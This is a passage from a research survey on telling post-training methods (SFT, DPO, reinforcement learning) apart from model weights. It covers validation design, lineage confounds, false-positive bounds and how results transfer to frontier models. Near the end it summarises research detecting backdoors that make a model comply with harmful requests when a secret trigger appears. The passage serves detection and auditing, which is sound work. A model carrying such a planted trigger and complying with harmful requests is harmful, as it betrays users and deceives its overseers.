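Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close to providing such groups in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They applied five training sequences to the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by DPO and GRPO in either order. The training data were survey questions on which two demographic groups disagreed, and they varied the share of examples with one group's answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

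The main design yields 495 finished models across three pairs of groups. A classifier that has learned the training method should give the same label whichever group's answers dominate. The two longest sequences contain the same methods in a different order, so they also show whether a classifier recognises the last stage or the whole history. The researchers published their code and data, which would help others rebuild the collection.

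Their results suggest that one possible output measurement is how much a model exaggerates the majority in the data. Models tended to do this, but least when training ended with GRPO. However, the questions are narrow, and every sequence begins with SFT.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* covers the missing case of reinforcement learning without SFT. The researchers ran GRPO alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO from each pretraining checkpoint, using the same pool of mathematics questions.

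The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the checkpoint it started from. In the training runs examined, the chance of finding at least one correct answer in 32 attempts fell slightly when GRPO followed SFT but rose when GRPO started from the pretraining checkpoint. A classifier trained only on models from the usual SFT-then-GRPO sequence could associate reinforcement learning with a drop in this measure, and then mislabel RL-Zero models, which skip SFT.

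Results also varied by seed. Among GRPO runs started from checkpoints with 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some improved substantially on test questions while others hardly improved, even when their training rewards looked almost identical. The researchers ran four seeds at these early checkpoints and reported the best. That is reasonable for showing what GRPO can do, but a forensic collection should keep the failed runs, because they were also trained with GRPO and have the same stage label.

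*WildTrace* includes DPO and GRPO runs on Olmo 3 7B that use Ai2's data for the Instruct branch and the same peak learning rate, $10^{-6}$. A classifier couldn't separate these runs by peak learning rate, although they start from different checkpoints and differ in length.

### The state of direct method classifiers

As of December 2026, no published classifier appears to distinguish SFT, DPO and RLVR by comparing a checkpoint with its starting model, with accuracy reported across the open model families. Existing tools address related problems. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, proposes a weight measurement for telling whether a developer trained a model from scratch or post-trained someone else's, but the measurement doesn't identify the training method.

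The nearest attempt is *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026), which built 38 LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Ten were trained with SFT on the preferred answers in a human preference dataset. Fourteen were trained with DPO on reversed preferences, eight to make the model more harmful and six to make it less helpful. Another ten were made by activation steering, which here means writing a direction found in the model's activations straight into the adapter, without gradient training. The remaining four came from an earlier pilot.

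Paul summarised each adapter by the sizes and directions of its singular components and fitted a logistic regression to these features. The classifier separated the SFT adapters from each DPO group with an AUROC of 1.00. But the DPO adapters had learned from reversed preferences, so the classifier may have detected the difference in data rather than in training method. It also separated the two DPO groups from each other with an AUROC of 1.00, and these groups differ only in their data.

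The random seed is another possible explanation, because the DPO adapters all used the same seed while the SFT seeds varied. Within each DPO group, the adapters differed mainly in the number of training steps, so a random split probably put very similar adapters in both the fitting and test sets. The test set for the broadest comparison contained only 11 adapters.

The classifier also failed on steering adapters, which are made by a different method. After training to separate DPO adapters from SFT ones, it rated every steering adapter as more normal than every DPO adapter (AUROC 0.00). Paul concludes that such a monitor needs separate calibration for each method. The collection has no reinforcement learning adapters, so it can't be used to answer the main forensic question.

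### Fitting on one collection and testing on another

Purpose-built collections can provide many examples with controlled settings, while public releases show how real developers train models. It therefore makes sense to fit a classifier on the purpose-built collections, fix its features and thresholds, and then test it once on the public releases.

The ProbeX results support building the collection around the model under investigation. To classify the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, for instance, researchers could start from Ai2's SFT checkpoint and train many models with SFT, DPO and GRPO, using overlapping learning rates and several datasets. They could then test the classifier on Ai2's own DPO checkpoint. They would have to exclude Ai2's preference data from the runs used to fit the classifier, or it might succeed by recognising the dataset.

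Small runs may not resemble a developer's full training stage. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, light GRPO hardly changed how strongly a few features dominated the connection graph, while the production post-training of Google's Gemma 2 2B changed it more clearly. The researchers caution that the Gemma result comes from a single pair of models and that testing a chat model on plain text may explain part of the shift. Still, if a classifier is trained only on light runs, a public release could have values outside the range of its training data.

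If the classifier fails on a public family and researchers adjust it in response, that family becomes part of the fitting data, so it would help to keep one family untouched until the end. AMD's Instella-MoE is a reasonable choice for SFT and DPO, but because it relies on Ai2's data, it can't test whether the classifier works on unfamiliar data.

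## How many independent models a validation needs

A classifier's reported accuracy on the public releases is only as convincing as the number of independent cases behind it. Two cases are independent if the result on one doesn't help predict the result on the other. Checkpoints from one lineage aren't independent because they share pretraining data and starting weights, and usually a developer's code and habits. Ai2 followed much the same recipe for the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3, so a classifier that correctly labels the DPO stage of the 8B version will probably get the 70B version right too, and the second success adds little evidence.

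Linguists have the same problem when they count languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that languages with a common ancestor are not independent data points. One adjustment per language family doesn't fully correct for this, because some languages in a family are more closely related than others. Spanish, for example, is closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Models also vary in how closely they are related. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have different base models but similar post-training recipes. Instella-MoE has its own architecture but uses much of Ai2's data.

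### How a random split rewards recognising the family

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical test for Parkinson's disease based on walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten recordings. If researchers split the recordings at random, the classifier is trained on recordings from all four people. It learns to label a speed of 0.4 metres per second as healthy, and it scores 100%. On new people it would score about 50%.

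The same effect appeared in real smartphone data from 30 people doing six activities. Splitting the recordings at random gave an error rate of about 2%. When each person's recordings were all in either the training set or the test set, the error rate was 27% with only two people and fell to about 7% with the most training data.

A classifier of training methods could take the same shortcut, because lineages are easy to recognise. *PhyloLM* (2024) compared the outputs of five models descended from Mistral 7B and correctly reconstructed their family tree. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) notes that two models in one family can have similar weights and outputs even when neither descends from the other.

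The shortcut works when labels correlate with families or developers, as they do in the *COOPSHIFT* panel (Liu et al.). The panel has 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base model, an SFT checkpoint and one later checkpoint.

| Lineage | Post-training developer | Method behind the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2 | DPO |
| Tülu 3 8B | Ai2 | DPO |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Hugging Face | DPO |
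| Zephyr 7B | Hugging Face | DPO |
| InternLM2 7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | RLHF |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | DeepSeek | GRPO |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Nvidia | RLHF |

A classifier could separate DPO from reinforcement learning perfectly on this panel by learning that Ai2 and Hugging Face use DPO and everyone else uses reinforcement learning. This confound wouldn't affect the study of cooperation, which compares stages within each lineage, but it would invalidate a test of training forensics.

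*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to check results from a random split. The check is to shuffle the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's recordings the same label, and refit the classifier. The shuffled labels carry no information about the disease, so any success above chance must come from recognising people. On voice recordings from 22 people, the classifier still reached an AUROC of about 0.95 with shuffled labels, and it did no better with the real ones.

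The check assumes that each person has one label. It would suit the table's comparison of DPO with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't directly apply to a lineage that contains SFT, DPO and RLVR stages.

### Holding out lineages, then developers

The remedy is to hold out every checkpoint of one lineage, fit the classifier on the other lineages, and test it on the held-out one. Researchers repeat this for each lineage. The fitting set must also exclude other sizes and reruns of the held-out models.

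Holding out one lineage at a time isn't strict enough for the panel above. If researchers hold out Tülu 3, the classifier can still learn Ai2's habits from Olmo 3. If they hold out DeepSeekMath, a classifier that labels any unfamiliar developer's model "reinforcement learning" will be right by luck. Holding out both Ai2 lineages together would expose this shortcut, because the classifier would mislabel both.

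*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) shows how much scores can drop under a stricter test. It evaluates detectors of rule violations on two families of datasets, compliance and safety. Within a family, AUROC was 0.78 to 0.98. Detectors fitted only on compliance data averaged 0.552 on the safety benchmarks, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Detectors fitted on safety data fell to about 0.3 on finance and law, so they tended to rank violations below non-violations.

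A classifier fitted on data from a single source can still learn shortcuts. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that chest X-ray classifiers lost half their predictive performance on images from new hospital systems. The researchers had expected images from a single region to contain fewer misleading patterns, but classifiers trained on such images also did poorly on images from elsewhere. A forensic classifier fitted only on Ai2's models could fail in the same way.

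Some researchers object to testing on entirely new people. Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* that this kind of split leaves an important problem unfixed. Chaibub Neto and colleagues raise a related concern, that in a varied population the classifier may see too few people to learn the real pattern, so the test understates what the classifier could achieve. Their solution is to recruit more people. Forensic researchers have few other lineages to add, so a poor score on held-out developers could mean either that the method leaves no recognisable trace or that the classifier saw too few examples of it.

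Saeb and colleagues emphasise that the right split depends on the intended use. An investigator who only examines new fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B can fit and test on that lineage, provided the test runs use new data and settings. A claim about any open model requires held-out lineages, and a claim about an unfamiliar company's model requires held-out developers.

### What seven correct lineages support

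Suppose a classifier labels all seven lineages correctly, each while held out, and a lineage counts as correct only if every stage in it is right. If the classifier's true accuracy on new lineages is $p$, the chance of seven successes is $p^7$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p=0.05^{1/7}\approx0.65$$

A classifier that is right on only 65% of lineages would have a one-in-20 chance of getting all seven right. At 95% confidence, a perfect score therefore supports only the claim that accuracy is at least 65%. It does rule out coin-flipping, which would have a one-in-128 chance of getting all seven right.

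Counting relatives as independent makes the same perfect score look much better:

| Unit counted | Number | Accuracy supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 21 | 87% |
| Training stages | 14 | 81% |
| Lineages | 7 | 65% |
| Post-training developers | 5 | 55% |

More measurements on the same models don't replace more independent models. Liu and colleagues had every checkpoint play 84 versions of their games several times each, but averaged the results within each lineage before comparing lineages. In six of the seven lineages, a longer visible history reduced cooperation more after SFT than in the base model. If larger and smaller reductions were equally likely, at least six of seven lineages would show a larger one about 6% of the time.

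Adding one model family greatly reduced an average effect in Naboulsi's study of invented citations. The first 12 checkpoints produced 43,200 answers but came from only two base-model families, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Among the base models, fabrication fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points when the prompt asked for citations. After Naboulsi added Qwen2.5-72B, the average fall was only 1.8 points.

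A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much related cases are worth. If $n$ models come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the number of independent cases they are equivalent to is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ten lineages each have 30 fine-tuned models and the correlation within a lineage is 0.3, the 300 models are worth about 31 independent ones. Training more models from the same ten bases could never raise that above about 33, so purpose-built populations can't replace new lineages, however large they are. The correlation is also hard to estimate when a classifier makes no errors, so counting lineages is the safer default.

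### How many negatives, and what a flag means

The same reasoning gives the number of negatives needed to limit false positives. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance that none of $n$ independent negatives is flagged is $(1-f)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, this chance must be under 0.05 when $f = 0.05$, which takes 59 negatives with no false positives. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299. If one negative is wrongly flagged, the requirements rise to 93 and 473.

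Far fewer than 59 lineages are fully documented. A classifier that wrongly flagged none of the ten in Kou and colleagues' dialect study could still have a false positive rate as high as 26%. Hugging Face may hold enough lineages. Among roughly 250,000 models there, Horwitz and colleagues found 196 family trees with at least 100 models each. But many are not language models, and few have reliable stage labels. The 20 largest trees contain half the models, so a random sample of 59 models would include many related ones.

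Criminal forensics has not settled how low the false-match rate must be. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed treating a comparison method as unreliable if it falsely declares a match one time in 20. *The Source and Soundness of PCAST's 5% Rule* (2017) criticises the council for barely explaining where that figure came from. In a later addendum, PCAST wrote that the acceptable rate depends on context and that a study's size affects the upper limit it can place on errors. The US Department of Justice announced it would not follow the council's recommendations.

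Context matters because the meaning of a flag depends on how common violations are. Suppose that one in ten developers who declare "SFT only" has secretly used reinforcement learning, and that a classifier detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are correct:

$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.05\times0.9}\approx0.67$$

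Among 1,000 developers, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 violators and 45 of the 900 who complied, so a third of its flags are false. If only one developer in 100 were a violator, about 85% of flags would be false at the same error rates.

These figures assume that researchers know the false positive rate. A classifier that made no errors on seven negatives could still have a false positive rate of nearly 35%, and then only about 22% of its flags in the first example would be correct. A flag that unreliable is too weak to support an accusation, though it could justify asking a developer for training records.

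Requiring two measurements to agree would reduce false positives, but only if they tend to fail on different models. Update sparsity and the size of the weight change both depend on the learning rate, so an SFT run at an unusually low rate could cause false positives in both.

### What reruns of one recipe can certify

Held-out lineages test whether a classifier works on new models. Researchers need reruns of a training stage's recipe to find out whether that stage changed a measurement by more than ordinary variation. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* proves a limit on what a given number of reruns can establish.

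Given a starting checkpoint and $k$ reruns, the sceptical explanation is that the stage moved the model no further than a change of random seed would. The proof expresses this as exchangeability, which treats the starting checkpoint as one more run, so swapping it with any rerun would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Call a model the odd one out if it is farther from each of the other models than any two of those are from each other. Only one model can be in that position. Suppose models A and B both were, and let C be a third model. For A to be the odd one out, the distance from A to C must exceed the distance from B to C. For B, the reverse must hold, which is impossible. Since each of the $k+1$ models has the same chance of being the odd one out, and at most one can be, the chance that it is the starting checkpoint is at most

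$$p=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

The argument uses only the order of the distances, so a larger effect doesn't lower the p-value if the order stays the same. In the main experiment, SFT moved the model 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. If the distances were normally distributed, that would correspond to a probability below $10^{-70}$, but four reruns can't show that they are. Four reruns support only $p\le1/5$. Reaching the conventional 0.05 takes 19 reruns, and the starting checkpoint must lie outside the band of every one. The researchers later trained 20 and reached 1/21.

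Comparing the reruns in pairs doesn't remove the limit, because each run appears in several pairs and so the pairs are not independent. This is true whether four runs form six pairs or 20 form 190. Rounding can also produce a very large number of standard deviations. An earlier draft of the paper reported 30.7 standard deviations for a second measurement, but the researchers withdrew the figure because the spread between runs was smaller than the last decimal place they had recorded.

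Exchangeability is a simplification, as the researchers acknowledge, because every rerun starts from the checkpoint that the proof treats as another run. An investigator could get a smaller $p$ from fewer runs by assuming a particular distribution, but van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among ten Pythia runs, which is a reason to be wary of that assumption.

The public Tülu 3 models include one pair of runs for the reinforcement learning stage, Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1. With $k=2$ there are three models, any of which could be the odd one out, so the best possible result is 1/3. Even 1/3 is generous, because the two runs are not true reruns of one recipe. The DPO stage has no second run. The researchers searched for one and found only a reward model built on the existing DPO checkpoint.

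A smaller design compares two recipes directly. Researchers train four models with each recipe, all from the same starting checkpoint, and measure how far each model moves from it. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight moved furthest, and in two of them all four come from the same recipe. If the recipes had the same effect, the probability of such a result would be at most 2/70, or 1/35. With only three models per recipe, that bound rises to 1/10.

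The SFT and DPO runs in the paper separated completely, although the researchers calculated the probability of this separation after seeing it. This design can test whether two recipes move a model by different amounts. It doesn't show that either stage's effect exceeds its own run-to-run variation, or that the training method caused the difference, since SFT also used a higher learning rate. The result also applies to only one base model, no matter how many reruns researchers add.

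### A validation protocol

Before testing, researchers should write down the measurements, thresholds and unit of counting, along with what they will conclude from each possible outcome. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* named four outcomes in advance for its DPO experiment, including an unusable band and too little data. It set a minimum of 200 preference pairs.

A written plan can still miss a flaw in the data. The researchers' first preference set met its stated condition, since all 900 rejected answers differed from the correct function call. But all of them were written reasoning rather than function calls, so DPO would have taught the model a format instead of correctness. The researchers noticed this before training and rebuilt the set.

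The held-out lineage has to stay out of every decision, not just the fitting. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for web attacks, excludes the held-out attack family from training, recalibration and the choice of every threshold. For each held-out model family, *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, picks the best of 15 pairs of measurements using only the other two families. The average AUROC was 0.935, but with only three families, this is weak evidence about a fourth.

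Researchers should then report both the error rates they aimed for and the rates they observed on the held-out lineages. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tests detectors that check whether a reply came from the model a provider claims to be using. The detectors were set for 5% false positives but produced 6% to 12%. In the Bayes example, a false positive rate of 12% would lower the share of flags that are correct from 67% to 45%.

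Checking whether reported probabilities are accurate requires even more lineages. If a well-calibrated classifier gives each of ten independent stages an 80% chance of having used reinforcement learning, six or fewer will have used it about 12% of the time. With seven lineages, researchers can list each prediction beside its outcome, but they can't establish that the probabilities are accurate.

A classifier also needs the option of returning no verdict. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of how to tell whether a model learned from another model's answers, separated its distilled and independent models perfectly. New models trained on paraphrased answers scored in the gap between the two groups, where "no verdict" would have been the right response. Replacing the distilled models in the reference set with ones trained on paraphrased text restored a clean separation. The paper also warns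 that the raw score can't limit the false positive rate, even with perfect separation.

The written plan should also specify when that option applies. Naboulsi decided in advance to label a key comparison "boundary-ambiguous" if it fell within two percentage points of a threshold and its confidence interval crossed that threshold. A plan for a forensic classifier could include a similar rule for scores near the cutoff, and for models whose learning rate or architecture lies outside the range the classifier was fitted on.

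Researchers should report how often a classifier returns no verdict, because this changes the limit they can put on its rate of false accusations. Suppose a classifier examines 59 independent negatives, returns no verdict on 20 and correctly clears the other 39. At 95% confidence, its rate of false accusations is below 5% across all negatives, but the limit is 7.4% among negatives that receive a verdict.

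## Applying the methods to larger and frontier models

Most of the measurements so far come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which their developers trained in a few documented stages. Frontier systems, the most capable models of their time, differ in size, architecture, training recipe and how much outsiders can see, and each difference could undermine particular measurements.

### What changes at the frontier

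DeepSeek-V4 is a useful example because its developer has outlined its training recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for different domains, using SFT and then GRPO. It then combines their skills in one model through on-policy distillation, which AMD also used in the final stage of Instella-MoE.

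A fixed threshold for how much weights change in post-training may not work across model sizes. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions. Relative to their original weights, Qwen models with less than a billion parameters changed three to four times as much as those with three billion or more. A threshold fitted on very small models would therefore be too high for larger ones.

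In a mixture-of-experts model, averaging a measurement over all weight matrices could hide changes in the attention matrices, where Rajani and colleagues found the largest changes in OLMo 2. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 routed experts in each of 61 layers, more than 23,000 in total, so a simple average would mostly reflect the experts.

Hu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed nearly all the expert matrices in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over ten consecutive training steps, 98% of these matrices changed at every step, and fewer than 0.5% never changed. Most individual weights inside the matrices still kept their values, so untouched experts account for little of the share of unchanged weights.

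Number formats matter more for very large models because developers often store them in 8 bits to save memory. In a common 8-bit format with three fraction bits, neighbouring values are 16 times as far apart as in bfloat16, so a weight must change much more before its stored value does. These formats usually store a scaling factor for each block of weights, and a small change in that factor alters every weight in the block. The share of unchanged weights could therefore be too high or too low, and a cutoff fitted on bfloat16 releases would not apply.

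The optimizer may differ as well. DeepSeek pretrained most of the V4 weights with Muon. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, whereas Muon makes the singular values of each weight matrix's update nearly equal. If DeepSeek also used Muon in post-training, the rotation and singular-value measurements could change even if the training method stayed the same.

Wu and colleagues found that SFT changes the output head much more than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek kept a version of Adam for this matrix, so a test for that pattern in a model like V4 could partly reflect a difference between two optimizers.

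### Alternating stages, merging and distillation

Many rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning make the total weight difference harder to interpret. Once a round of SFT has changed more than 80% of the weights, a later round of reinforcement learning will not restore their old values. An investigator who has only the base and finished models would see a dense change, whatever training followed the SFT.

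Averaging the weights of more specialists also makes the change look denser. If each specialist left a random 80% of the weights unchanged, an average of two would leave 64% unchanged, but an average of five would leave only about 33%. The real drop would be smaller, because training runs from the same starting model tend to change many of the same weights.

Averaging may also work poorly for models trained with reinforcement learning. When Wu and colleagues merged two such 7-billion-parameter models, the merged model scored below its parents' average on school mathematics, whereas merging two SFT models raised accuracy. That could be one reason for developers to prefer distillation.

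Distillation is a problem for a classifier whose only categories are SFT and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods on Qwen3-8B in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*. They applied distillation and GRPO separately to the same SFT checkpoint, using mathematics prompts, and measured the SFT stage relative to the base model.

| Stage | Unchanged weights | Rotation of leading directions in one layer | Relative change in singular values (NSS) |
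|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.1% | above 10° | around $10^{-3}$ |
| On-policy distillation | 51.6% | about 1° | around $10^{-4}$ |
| RLVR with GRPO | 77.2% | below 0.5° | around $10^{-5}$ |

Distillation falls between the other two methods on every measurement, and the earlier 27.5% cutoff would label it reinforcement learning. For a model like DeepSeek-V4, that label would match the training history, since the teachers had been through GRPO, but the measurement wouldn't be good evidence for it. A student could show a similarly sparse change even if its teachers had never been through reinforcement learning.

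Shen and colleagues found one pattern that might identify distillation. They compared the 16 strongest directions of the weight change at each saved checkpoint with those at the end of training. Under distillation the two sets already matched closely at the first checkpoint, while under SFT and RLVR they converged gradually. An investigator would need checkpoints from within the training stage to see this, which frontier developers rarely publish.

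### Measurements above 14 billion parameters

Only a few models of this size appear to have published counts of the weights left unchanged over a complete training stage. The table compares three of them with smaller models measured by the same test. Mukherjee and colleagues measured Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and Zhu and colleagues measured UloRL-A3B, a Qwen3 model trained on mathematics.

| Model | Method | Largest difference counted as unchanged | Unchanged weights | Smaller models, same test |
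|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | $10^{-5}$ | 95.2% | 81.4% (Tülu 3 8B) |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | $10^{-8}$ | 87.6% | 76.0% (Tülu 3 8B) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 671B mixture of experts | GRPO | $10^{-5}$ | 86.0% | 68.5% (DeepSeekMath 7B) |
| UloRL-A3B, 30B mixture of experts | GRPO | none (exact test) | 91.7% | 36.3–79.9% (11 RLVR models) |

The larger model has the higher figure in every row, which fits Mukherjee and colleagues' remark that larger models within a family tend to change fewer of their weights. But Tülu 3 is the table's only comparison within a single family. Its 8-billion-parameter model changed 3.9 times as large a share of its weights as the 70-billion-parameter model under the looser tolerance, but only 1.9 times as large a share under the tighter one. The larger run may also have used a lower learning rate, as is common for larger models, which would leave more weights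 unchanged regardless of size.

The other two models differ from their smaller counterparts in architecture as well as size. DeepSeek also distributed its checkpoints in an 8-bit format, and converting them to bfloat16 for the comparison could have affected the count.

In Zhu and colleagues' other figures for Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning, the share of unchanged weights shows no steady trend with model size. It was 79.3% at 4 billion parameters, between 69.5% and 79.9% in three models at 8 billion, 68.3% at 14 billion, and 91.7% in the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Different teams trained these models, so differences in data and settings could easily hide an effect of size.

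Shen and colleagues come closer to a controlled test of size, though only for distillation and only up to 14 billion parameters. Students with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all distilled from the same 32-billion-parameter teacher, kept 51.7%, 51.6% and 56.6% of their weights unchanged. When the 8-billion-parameter student was trained on code instead of mathematics, 57.1% of its weights stayed unchanged, so the choice of data mattered about as much as size.

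These few points show that sparse updates also occur in larger models, but they can't establish how fast the share rises with size or whether size is the cause.

The contrast with SFT also holds at 70 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT left 6–15% of weights unchanged across models including Tülu 3 70B, so the unchanged shares after SFT and DPO differ by at least 80 percentage points in that model. A simple cutoff would still misclassify its DPO stage as reinforcement learning, by an even wider margin than at 8 billion parameters.

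Researchers have measured how many weights change in a single training step across a much wider range of model sizes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights stayed unchanged per step in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that at least 98% did in models with 8, 30, 106 and 671 billion parameters. The largest model soon settled above 99.5%, but the 106-billion-parameter model stayed at about 98–99%, below the 30-billion-parameter model. Changes accumulate over a run, so these figures don't show what share of weights a complete training stage would leave unchanged.

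As of December 2026, no comparable figure appears to exist for Tülu 3 405B, although Ai2 has released its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each checkpoint takes up about 810 gigabytes in bfloat16, but a program can compare two of them one matrix at a time without running either model. The measurement would therefore take little compute, and it would add a third model size to the only family that has figures for two.

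There also appear to be no stage-by-stage measurements of the leading open-weight models of 2026. Outsiders usually have at most a base model and a finished one to compare.

### Longer reinforcement learning

Frontier developers probably use far more computing power for reinforcement learning than any open release has. The nearest public evidence is Zhu and colleagues' measurements of ProRL, a long training run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. ProRL left 38.4% of the weights unchanged, and a second version that used a different algorithm left 36.3% unchanged, compared with about half in shorter runs from the same checkpoint.

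The two ProRL models score only about 11 and 9 percentage points above the 27.5% cutoff. Their scores are closer to the highest SFT score in that comparison, 18.8%, than to the highest reinforcement learning scores.

However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. In a much shorter run of PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues saw the share of unchanged weights fall and then level off near 80%. They conjecture that run length affects this share mainly early in training.

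The different equality tests explain part of the contrast between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ProRL. If R1-Zero's figure fell by about 24 points under the exact test, as DeepScaleR's did, it would be about 62%, still far above ProRL's. Run length alone therefore doesn't determine the result. Model size, learning rate and the number of updates per step could all contribute.

A much longer reinforcement learning run could still erase the difference from SFT. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 30,000 updates in random directions would move a weight of 0.02 nearly three times the distance needed to change its stored value. A sparsity test could then miss the developers who use reinforcement learning most, who are also those a limit on such training would most concern.

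### When the starting checkpoint is missing

All these measurements require the weights from before the post-training stage being studied. For closed models, outsiders don't have the weights from before or after it, and some open-weight releases include only the finished model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the output heads of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, but could not do this for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, because only the instruction-tuned version is public.

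In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested how much the starting weights help in a related task, finding backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour someone has planted in a model that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In their examples, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

The method decomposes the weight difference into singular directions and keeps the 20 strongest from each of two matrices per layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records how closely the activations align with each direction. It flags any later prompt that produces an alignment outside the usual range.

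The method was tested on five backdoored models trained with PPO, both with and without subtracting the starting weights. With subtraction, it caught 99% to 100% of the triggered prompts, with false positive rates below 1% on ordinary conversations.

Without subtraction, the method still caught every triggered prompt on two models, but it caught 41%, 7% and 6% on the other three. Zhong and Raghunathan had loosened the settings for this test, so about 10% of ordinary conversations also raised a flag. On the two worst models, triggered prompts were therefore less likely to raise a flag than ordinary conversations. The researchers suspect that noise left over from the models' random initial weights causes the failures.

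The two successes show that finished weights can contain a clear trace even when the starting model is unavailable. However, an investigator would not know in advance whether a given model was an easy case. A training method may also leave a more diffuse trace than a backdoor, which is a narrow behaviour with a definite trigger.

The reference for these five models was the Llama 2 7B base model, so the weight difference included ordinary safety training as well as the backdoor. Detection still worked, so an imperfect reference may be enough to find a planted behaviour.

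The total weight change from base to finished model is much less useful for identifying stages. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) examines the stages of an OLMo 2 model separately. SFT changed the weights by 9.8% of their original size. The total change had the same size and shape to within 0.001, so DPO and reinforcement learning are almost invisible in it.

The DPO checkpoint had 39% of its weights exactly unchanged from its immediate predecessor, and the reinforcement learning checkpoint had 52%. Even with the right reference, rounding limits the finer measurements. Only 3% of the directions in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than those in a simulation of rounding alone.

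Using the wrong reference checkpoint can be worse than having none, because it gives a precise but misleading number. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of weights changed in every Qwen3-14B variant, whether trained with SFT or reinforcement learning. That conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that 68.3% of weights were unchanged in a reinforcement learning model trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. One possible explanation is that the paper compared variants trained from the base model with Qwen's finished model, so the differences included all of Qwen's own post-training. The same error probably affected two of Qi and colleagues' figures.

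An inspection agreement could avoid the problem by requiring developers to hand over the checkpoint from before each training stage. The inspector would then have to verify that each checkpoint was the real starting point for its stage.

### Arguments for and against transfer

The best reason to expect small-model results to transfer is that large and small models learn in much the same way. Developers train both with many small gradient steps, usually starting from a pretrained model and often using a low-precision copy of the weights. The single-step measurements look similar from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, in both dense and mixture-of-experts models.

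The contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning also recurs in several families. Zhu and colleagues found similar striped patterns of changed weights in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. In a controlled comparison, Shen and colleagues found SFT and RLVR at opposite ends on sparsity, rotation and singular values. If these contrasts come from the training objective and from training on the model's own answers, larger models should show them too.

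But a difference between training methods can hold on a larger model even when a threshold set on a smaller one fails. Suppose RLVR always leaves more weights unchanged than SFT on the same model. The unchanged share might be 75% for RLVR and 10% for SFT after a short run on a small model, but 25% and 2% after much longer training on a large one. A cutoff of 27.5% would identify RLVR on the small model but miss it on the large one.

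*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that the relative change from base to finished model was about ten times smaller in Mistral v0.3 than in v0.1, with a similar drop from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2. A cutoff fitted on the earlier version of either family could therefore have failed on the later one, even without an increase to frontier size.

The paper also shows how easily differences between recipes can mislead. The relative change was 0.006 in Mistral v0.3, 0.045 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.110 to 0.156 in Llama 3.2 models. The paper attributes the small change in Mistral to a recipe that was mostly SFT, and the large one in Llama 3.2 to heavier use of RLHF. Qi and colleagues' stage-by-stage measurements suggest the opposite, since SFT usually changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did. Comparing base and finished models can't show which stage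 caused the difference, because it measures only the combined change from all the stages.

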